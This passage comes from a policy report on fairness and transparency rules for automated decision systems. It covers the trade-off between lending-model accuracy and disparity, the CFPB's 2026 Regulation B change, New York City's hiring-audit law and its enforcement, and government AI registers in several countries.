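No regulator has specified how much accuracy a lender must give up to narrow the gap between groups. In most banks, staff who manage model risk want the most accurate model and fair lending staff want a smaller gap, so the two sides negotiate each case. One outside specialist described the question as a major source of frustration.

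Some modellers refuse to accept any loss of measured performance. Many lenders measure performance with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, or KS, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the share of defaulters and the share of good borrowers that the model would reject. If a cut-off rejects 70% of defaulters and 20% of good borrowers, the difference is 0.50. One interviewee described modellers whose model had a KS of 0.50 and who would not consider an alternative with 0.49. Another had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC, another performance measure, was meaningful. A difference that small is not evidence that one model is better, because the variation between test samples on the German credit data was about 20,000 times as large.

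Lenders also tolerate much larger losses of accuracy for other reasons. A model gets less accurate as the economy and the lender's customers change, and one interviewee said a lender may let it deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. The interviewee asked why a loss too small to matter for the bank's safety should matter when the purpose is to reduce discrimination. Modellers can reply that the losses add up, because a model that starts out less accurate will still deteriorate as it ages. That is a reason to count the initial loss, but a bank that ignores a 2.5% loss for months has little basis for calling a 0.5% loss intolerable.

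In 2020 Upstart, an online lender that uses machine learning, agreed with two advocacy groups that the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax would review its model for discrimination. The firm's final report, in 2024, recorded an impasse over whether an alternative model with smaller gaps between groups was accurate enough. Relman Colfax proposed to accept an alternative if its performance fell within the range of statistical uncertainty around the original model's, but Upstart did not agree.

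An advantage of the monitor's test is that nobody has to pick a percentage. But the range of uncertainty depends on how much data the lender has. With a few thousand loans, it may be wide enough to allow a costly loss, and with millions, it may be so narrow that almost no alternative passes. A loss can also be real even when there is too little data to prove it. It would be more useful to state the expected loss in dollars next to the number of additional people who would get loans, and to set the limit before anyone sees the candidate models.

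In practice, whether to adopt a fairer model is a business decision. The fair lending team advises, but an executive can reject a workable alternative as too expensive and accept the legal risk. Suppose the fairer model would reduce the bank's profit by $150,000 a year, and a discrimination case would cost it $5 million. If the chance of a case is 2% a year, the expected legal cost of keeping the old model is $100,000 a year, and an executive who cares only about profit keeps it. If frequent examinations raise the chance to 5%, the expected cost rises to $250,000 and the same executive switches. Fewer examinations can change which models banks use even if the law stays the same.

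The bank then prepares a file for the examiners that describes the model, its features, performance and test results, lists any alternatives the bank found, and explains why it did or did not adopt them. Black and colleagues found that teams often put their effort into justifying a gap on paper rather than reducing it. Some lenders argue that the whole industry uses the same practice, and others point to lost profit. Examiners can check whether a bank searched for alternatives more easily than whether it wanted to find any. They could ask how many candidate models it trained, how it chose them and which ones it rejected, since a list of 30 models that each drop one feature is a sign of a weak search.

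### Using race data to repair a model

Many lenders fear that using information about race to reduce a disparate impact could itself be disparate treatment, so they have separated the people who build models from the people who test them. Usually the builders never see applicants' race, and often they do not see the test results either. One engineer said the testers would tell the builders to change a model without showing them the analysis, so the builders did not know what to change. An engineer at another firm left partly because of such rules.

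This separation did little harm when a team could rebuild a small scorecard quickly. Testers need much longer to understand a complex model, and each attempted fix requires another exchange between two teams that cannot speak openly. Some banks have partly solved this. One lets builders use a tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anybody's race, but limits how often they can use it. A builder who ran it 150 times could adjust the model until the estimated bias disappeared, and the bank's lawyers think this would be using race indirectly.

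Other firms use race data at a later or earlier stage. One firm's software trains many candidate models without race data and uses the data only to measure the results and guide the search, an approach the firm's lawyers approved. Another firm used adversarial training, in which a second program typically tries to guess each applicant's race from the first model's scores, and the first model is penalized when the guess is accurate. Race then directly influences training, although the finished model doesn't use it as an input.

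In the table above, Candidate B approves 160 fewer white applicants a year than the original model. The legal worry is that a white applicant it turns down could say the bank refused her because it had picked a model for its racial results.

One reply is that candidate B applies the same rules to every applicant and does not use race as an input. The legal scholar Pauline Kim, whose analysis Black and colleagues follow, argues that the law does not forbid every use of race in designing a model, and that nobody is entitled to the particular model a firm would otherwise have built. The bank's choice therefore differs from the city's in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. The firefighters had already studied for and taken that exam, while applicants for next year's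 loans have not yet relied on any model. Lending also differs from promotion because a bank can approve more people in one group without refusing anyone in another, as candidate A does.

These replies are stronger when a lender chooses among finished models than when it uses adversarial training, in which race affects every step of training. Regulators never fully approved many of the newer methods, so cautious banks kept using drop-one analysis even though most interviewees thought modern models needed something better.

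### The bureau removes disparate impact from Regulation B

Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, has not recognised disparate impact since 21 July 2026. For almost 50 years, it had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for lending. The CFPB replaced this with a statement that ECOA does not provide for one.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) begins with the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws that mention the effects of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids a seller or landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA contains no such phrase, and the regulators who adopted the effects test in 1977 relied only on reports by congressional committees. The CFPB also worries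 that the test pushed lenders to balance their results by race, which may violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and discouraged new methods that could extend credit to more people. The trade body America's Credit Unions, in *Final Regulation B rule will provide clarity and protect consumers*, likewise expects the rule to reduce uncertainty and leave more room for innovative lending programmes.

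Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that a Senate report told courts to use *Griggs* as a guide when interpreting ECOA. Agencies under both parties had read ECOA to cover disparate impact for half a century.

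The critics have a better argument based on the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. That section does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that a neighbouring clause lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. That clause would be pointless if the section banned only intentional discrimination, and ECOA has no similar clause. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on a single exemption that Congress added years after the original Act.

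The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted them with little discussion, and two have assumed without deciding that the Act allows them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that borrowers can still sue and that courts need not defer to the bureau's interpretation. For now, the rule has changed what the bureau enforces, but a court could still hold that the statute requires more than the rule does.

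Critics also argue that intent is hard to prove when a program writes the rules. Under the new wording, a neutral-looking feature is still illegal if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. This covers a manager who adds postcode to keep Black customers out, but not a lender that uses a model of 500 decision trees and refuses Black applicants more often because of combinations of features nobody chose or noticed. The CFPB accepts that neutral policies will escape liability under the Act and says Congress chose this.

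### What survives in housing and state law

The change matters most for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. The Fair Housing Act still forbids unjustified disparate impact in mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but an agency cannot repeal the Act or overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi also has some law on credit discrimination, although not all cover disparate impact. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Maryland wrote a ban on discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May.

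| A Black borrower's loan application | Laws she could use to challenge a disparate impact |
|---|---|
| Mortgage in any state | Fair Housing Act, and state law in some states |
| Personal loan in New York | State law |
| Personal loan in Mississippi | Only ECOA, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

A national lender therefore still has reasons to test, since it would save little by building a tested model for New York and an untested one for Mississippi. But the CFPB declined lenders' request to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their results, partly because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation. Lenders now face state regulators who may penalise an unexplained gap between racial groups and a federal bureau that considers racial balancing potentially unconstitutional. The safest course is probably to keep testing and to search for alternative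 models using the method that keeps race data furthest from training, even if it finds fewer.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., arguing among other things that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and analysed the costs inadequately, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. No ruling on the rule had appeared in either case by early December.

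### Weaker examinations and new guidance on models

The CFPB had stopped most examinations for disparate impact before it changed the regulation. Black and colleagues cite a memo in which the agency announced that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistical evidence, which is usually the only evidence available when a model is opaque. Because regulators have discretion to demand more or less than the written rules do, a new administration can weaken supervision without changing those rules. Examinations are confidential, so the public may not notice the change for years.

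The bureau's staffing and funding are also in dispute. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court stopped the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the bureau's workforce. *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in September that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful. Neither ruling requires the bureau to examine lenders for disparate impact.

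Bank regulators have also eased the pressure from SR 11-7, guidance that since 2011 had told banks how to manage model risk. Model risk is the danger of losing money or making bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The guidance's purpose was sound banking rather than fairness, but it gave banks a reason to keep lists of their models, have independent staff check them and monitor their performance. Fair lending teams rely on the resulting records.

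On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, summarises the new guidance. The guidance still covers how banks should develop, test, validate and monitor models, including those bought from vendors. But the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and relevant to smaller banks only if they have many complex models or unusual activities. They say they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models at the same time.

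The new guidance applies to the boosted trees in the example, because it defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical or similar theory to turn data into estimates. It leaves out generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. A bank that used a language model to read applicants' letters and recommend refusals would still have to obey ECOA and send accurate refusal notices, but it would have no model risk guidance written for that system. The regulators said in April that they planned to ask banks and the public for information about such uses.

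Relaxing the guidance is reasonable for a small bank with one simple scorecard, because a full validation could cost more than any mistake it found. But a bank's size is a poor guide to how much harm its models can do to applicants. A bank with $5 billion in assets can buy the same boosted trees as a large bank and use them to refuse thousands of people, and its staff are less likely to be able to test the product. The vendor may not have tested it either, because ECOA applies to lenders and not to companies that only sell credit scores.

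## Publishing audit results: New York City's hiring law

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have some hiring software audited for bias every year and to post the results on their websites. Bank examiners, by contrast, read lenders' test results in confidence. New York's law was the first in the world to require private firms to commission and publish such audits, and researchers have studied both the audits and the city's enforcement in detail.

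### What employers must do

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to test each "automated employment decision tool" for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify people and that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

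The audit must be less than a year old whenever the employer uses the tool. The auditor must not have helped build the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date it started using the tool. For each group, the summary gives the number of applicants, the share the tool selected and the impact ratio. It also gives the number of people whose sex or race the auditor did not know.

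Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice. The notice must list the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, though the employer doesn't have to provide one.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to stop using a tool with poor audit results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms this in its official answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), but warns that other laws still forbid discrimination. An employer could post an impact ratio of 0.3 for Black applicants and still comply with Local Law 144.

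The department's penalties range from $375 to $1,500 per violation, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), and can build up daily. A firm fined the maximum every day for a year would owe $547,500. The law does not specify whether violations are counted per tool, per job advert or per applicant, so the real maximum could be much higher.

### Scores, small groups and pooled data

Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of all applicants. This can hide a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose the retail chain's ranking tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 500 of each are above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. If the recruiter opens only the 100 highest-scoring résumés, and 30 are from women and 70 from men, the impact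 ratio for having a résumé opened is 0.43.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate. The rule is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but a percentage cutoff is a poor way to do that. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, which is large enough to test. In one of the department's invented examples, with 168 applicants, a group of four men is 2.4% of the total and must be included. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties the group for the highest rate. If the fourth had too, the group's 100% rate would have become the benchmark for everybody, and the ratio for white men would have dropped from 0.47 to about 0.35 with no change in their scores.

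Employers can also pool their data. A small firm has too few applicants for a reliable test, so the rules let it use an audit based on several employers' records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. The rules set no minimum contribution, and the other employers may have been filling quite different jobs. Suppose the chain's tool selects 18% of its 500 female applicants and 30% of its 500 male applicants, a ratio of 0.60. If the chain adds these to 49,000 applications from employers that selected 30% of each sex, it can post the pooled ratio of 0.99.

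If there isn't enough real data, the auditor can use test data. The department's only requirement for test data is that the summary include their source. The department forbids auditors to infer people's sex or race, although lenders do this using names and addresses.

### Reading an audit line by line

The City of New York includes a model audit in its rules, with invented figures for a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its lines:

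| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Hispanic men | 205 | 90 | 43.9% | 0.841 |
| Hispanic women | 190 | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |
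| Sex or race unknown | 250 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The city's model table contains a mistake that hides one of its largest gaps. It shows a ratio of 0.97 for all Hispanic applicants, which is close to equal, but much lower ratios for Hispanic men and Hispanic women separately. Together, these two groups make up 395 applicants, of whom the tool selected 172, or 43.5%, so the ratio for all Hispanic applicants should be about 0.84. A Hispanic woman reading the table before applying for a job would see in the first two lines that the tool selects women about as often as men, and the incorrect 0.97 could reassure her further.

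The ratio for Black applicants, also 0.84, passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap in selection rates is too large to attribute to chance (*z* = 2.6). If the tool had selected Black applicants at the white rate, about 32 more would have gone forward. The only ratio below 0.8 in the model is for Native American women, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants, so an auditor could have left their ratio out.

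In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate how much missing data could change a ratio. If all 250 applicants of unknown race in the last line were Black and the tool rejected every one, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51. If it selected every one, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither is likely. If the unknown applicants instead have the same racial mix as the others, about 38 of them are Black and the ratio is between 0.77 and 0.94. That range includes 0.8, so the reader cannot tell whether the tool passes the four-fifths rule.

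She also doesn't learn which jobs these people applied for, whether those rejected were qualified, or what anyone did about the gaps. The model uses records from several employers, so it may be a poor guide to the employer she is applying to.

### How few audits appeared

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students acted as job-seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but did not apply for jobs.

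| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The search was difficult, and fewer than a third of the documents that students thought might be audits were actually audits. Some employers put the audit in a page footer or among their privacy notices.

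These counts do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may have an audit that it has not published, or has posted somewhere hard to find. A missing notice may have been sent by email. Some of these cases are lawful and others are not, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

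The uncertainty arises mainly because employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The retail chain seems to be outside the law if it gives the tool's score and years of experience equal weight, but it is covered if it gives the score 51% and experience 49%. Nobody outside the firm can see the weights. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

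The narrow definition was deliberate. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who carried out these audits or helped employers with them, and on public comments about the draft rules. Civil rights groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and it stayed. Interviewees who knew how the law had been drafted said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition.

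Employers may also be hiding bad results. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits that the students found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors gave impressions rather than counts, but Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8. Employers have a plausible motive to hide such results, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more than the city's fines.

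### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit, although more than 98% use software to track applicants.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier study, nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. Most of the difference arises because the first figure is a share of audits and the second is a share of single ratios. The city's model audit has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 40% of such audits would have at least one below 0.8.

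Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their worst-case calculation to the published ratios and found that 70% could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones. That assumption is more realistic than the worst case, though people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it.

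When audits pooled data from several employers, it was hard to tell how much came from the employer that had posted the audit. Reports from the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seemed to share some results for tools made by the vendor HireVue. That may be legal, but the results JetBlue posted could be based mainly on people who applied to a bank.

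About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which makes the result almost worthless, because random scores will be similar across groups whatever the real tool does. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rules require.

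The interviews in *Auditing Work* help explain the poor quality. The law binds employers, but vendors usually hold the data, and some refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city forbids it. One client without data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

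### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department had received very few complaints and had not checked whether its complaint system worked.

The complaint process did not work well. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Operators often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer. The department also asks applicants for the name and type of the tool, but an employer that sends no notice has not given them this information.

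The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, counted by issue rather than by company, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting of results. The department had taken its 32 companies from researchers' lists of firms that had published audits, so it was checking employers that had made some effort to comply. It missed most of what the Comptroller found, even though it was working from public documents. Its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

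*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the city's response. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells the audits the law requires and so gains from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, technical help with reviewing audits, and checks that employers renew their audits each year. It refused to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak argument, because the department mostly waits for complaints and loses most of them, so it would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

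Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In a speech in the autumn, Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department's investigators also have to cover personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, which leaves them less time for hiring audits. But Levine would not need a new law to reverse the decision to rely on complaints.

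### Scope, enforcement or publication

The law's weak results could come from its narrow scope, from poor enforcement, or from a mistaken belief that publication changes what employers do. The scope needs fixing first. If an investigator obtained the retail chain's records and found that it gave the score the same weight as experience, the investigator would have to close the case because the law would not apply. If the law covered any score that affects who advances, as Colorado's does, employers could not exempt themselves as easily, and a missing audit would be stronger evidence of a violation.

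Stronger enforcement would help even under the present definition. The department could begin with the posted audits, which it can review without a subpoena, and then ask vendors' known customers why they have posted nothing. Enforcement would also put honest companies at less of a disadvantage, since competitors that post nothing now run little risk.

Publishing audits helps job applicants the least, although it was meant to help them. Applicants rarely find the audits, cannot tell whether the figures describe the job they want, and often cannot afford to turn down work over an impact ratio. Bank examinations made lenders test their models even though the results were not published. But publication let outsiders discover the random scores, the shared results and the missing data, none of which the city had reported. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with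 the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator keep all audits on one public website. Researchers could then still examine the audits, and the law would not rely on applicants to monitor employers.

Defenders of the law say that it created a market for audits and made companies think about bias for the first time. Some evidence supports this. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 audit firms, and some interviewees in *Auditing Work* said that clients had begun to document their systems and discuss them with staff. One described the law as a poor first attempt that would make later ones better. But clients choose and pay their auditors, and one firm in Gerchick and colleagues' collection marked tools as having "passed" even when it lacked data on most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

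Other states have not copied the audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has made it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they test it. Connecticut's new law, which starts in October 2027, borrows some of New York's framework but requires notices instead of audits. Cunningham and Witt note that Connecticut's courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when an employer is accused of discrimination. Testing can therefore help an employer there, whereas a New York employer with bad results may be safest not publishing them.

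## Public registers and impact assessments for government systems

Governments also publish information about the systems they use themselves. A public register lists an agency's systems and briefly describes each one. An impact assessment is a questionnaire about a system's possible effects on people, which the agency completes before using the system. Neither usually contains the comparison between groups that New York's hiring law requires of employers.

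| Government | Who has to publish | Entries | What an entry contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Federal departments, before they use a system | No current total found | Results of the assessment, including the impact level |
| United Kingdom | Central government departments and the public bodies attached to them | 125 in April 2026 | A plain summary and technical detail |
| Netherlands | No general duty as of July 2025 | 1,450 in June 2026 | Purpose, status, category and any impact assessment |
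| United States | Federal agencies outside defence and intelligence, every year | 3,611 for 2025 | Purpose and stage of use, with safeguards for high-impact systems |
| New York City | City agencies, every year | A record number in March 2026, figure not given | Name and purpose of each tool |

The British count comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, the Dutch one from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) and the American one from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a recount of the government's own file. The totals are hard to compare. The Dutch register includes simple programs that the EU AI Act's database of high-risk systems would leave out, such as one that checks number plates at a pedestrian zone. Only 1,040 of the American entries describe systems in full use, and most of the others describe plans, pilots or retired systems.

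### From answers to safeguards in Canada

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a system goes into production. They must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The assessment score places the system at one of four levels, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact), which determines the safeguards it needs.

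Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit. Its staff answer that the software uses health records, that claimants are often short of money, and that a wrong refusal could last for months. Each of these answers adds points. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, such as whether the department had consulted outsiders and tested its data for bias. Each level covers about a quarter of the scale, so a score of 56% means level 3. But if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. With invented points, the calculation looks like this:

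| | Weak mitigation answers | Strong mitigation answers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk points | 112 of 200, or 56% | 112 of 200, or 56% |
| Mitigation points | 60% | 85% |
| Final score | 56% | 0.85 × 56% = 47.6% |
| Impact level | 3 | 2 |
| Peer review | At least one expert | At least one expert |
| Final decision on a claim | A person must make it | The software may make it |

Strong answers about mitigation let the department refuse claims without a human decision. Consultation and testing can reduce risk, so they deserve some credit. But the department scores itself, and a team that wants full automation has a reason to overstate its precautions. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the department cannot lower its impact level further by adopting the safeguards that level requires.

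The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper, lists challenges with the directive, including its scope, periodic review, explanations, peer review and the timing of publication. Timing matters because a department can publish its impact assessment just before a system launches, when outsiders have little chance to influence the design.

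### The British and Dutch registers

The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in 2025. Under the standard, departments describe their systems but do not score them. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, the first tier of each record is a plain summary for the public and the second gives experts more detail.

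By the end of 2025, departments had kept a promise to publish a record for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March of that year. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to them. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools, so any they overlooked were not counted as missing records. The science and technology ministry, DSIT, has reviewed the standard with CEIMIA, a Canadian AI centre, and in April 2026 the government was still considering the review's recommendations. DSIT is also studying how much detail it can publish without helping attackers.

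The Dutch register grew from 1,034 algorithm descriptions in July 2025 to 1,450 in June 2026. Amsterdam had published 69 and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined the register but published nothing. Asten, a municipality of about 17,000 people, listed 13 algorithms, and the city of Eindhoven listed six. Asten is unlikely to use twice as many algorithms as Eindhoven, so the counts probably depend more on how diligently officials report than on how many algorithms they use.

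The ministries set modest targets. The health ministry (Ministerie van VWS) told parliament that each of its organisations with "impactful" algorithms should publish at least one of them by the end of 2025 and the rest in 2026. The data protection authority wants registration to become compulsory for government bodies (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*, 2025).

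Some entries are also poor. In a 2023 student thesis, Janssen found that officials had correctly filled in only about 15% of the typed fields on average. The register may have improved since, but in August 2025 the impact assessment field was still blank in some entries for impactful algorithms.

### The American rules for high-impact AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines federal agencies' yearly lists of AI uses into one file. The total rose by about 70% in 2025, from 2,133 entries in 2024 (ExecutiveGov, *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*, 2026). Some of this growth reflects better reporting rather than more use of AI. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, largely because the agency began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

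OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver.

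Several systems stopped or moved back to an earlier stage around that time:

- The Labor Department told reporters that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It did not say how many there were.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs retired or moved back to development four high-impact systems that it had been using.
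- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond while they awaited a decision in their immigration case. It also retired a résumé-screening tool.

The Labor Department's statement is the clearest evidence that the rules stopped anything. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) gives no official reason for ICE's decisions, so they may have had nothing to do with the deadline. Where the rules did have an effect, it was probably because OMB ordered agencies to comply or stop, which a register alone does not do.

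Other agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying their systems. The Energy Department decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant were not high-impact after all, which may well be right for a general office tool. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted what it had written about safeguards. ICE changed the status of its number-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot", and limited pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards.

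AI Analytics' recount found 445 high-impact systems. For each safeguard, about 71% of these entries are blank, and only 16 entries list an established way to appeal. A blank does not prove that an agency skipped the safeguard, and the file may not include updates that agencies made between April and July. Veterans Affairs, for instance, has since filled in the required fields for the 90 high-impact systems it uses.

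### The audit of New York City

New York City agencies must report their algorithmic tools every year, and the city told reporters that its March 2026 list was its longest yet. But on 27 August, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli published a follow-up to a 2023 audit and found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools, some risk assessments are voluntary, and the public has no formal way to raise concerns.

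By April the city's technology office had only partly carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations. According to Smart Cities Dive, the unfinished work included requirements for approving tools, procedures to ensure data quality, and monitoring for accuracy and bias. City officials still disagreed about what counts as AI, so a longer list of tools is weak evidence of progress. If agencies used 200 tools and reported 50 one year and 80 the next, the list would grow by 60% but still omit 120.

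The city council passed laws in 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in the summer that it had budgeted for six posts, but it had announced nothing more about the office's work. Six people could not test every tool in a city government, but they could compare each agency's list with its software contracts, which would reveal many omissions.

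New York State published its own first list, which looks even less complete. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026).

### Telling hospitals what they are buying

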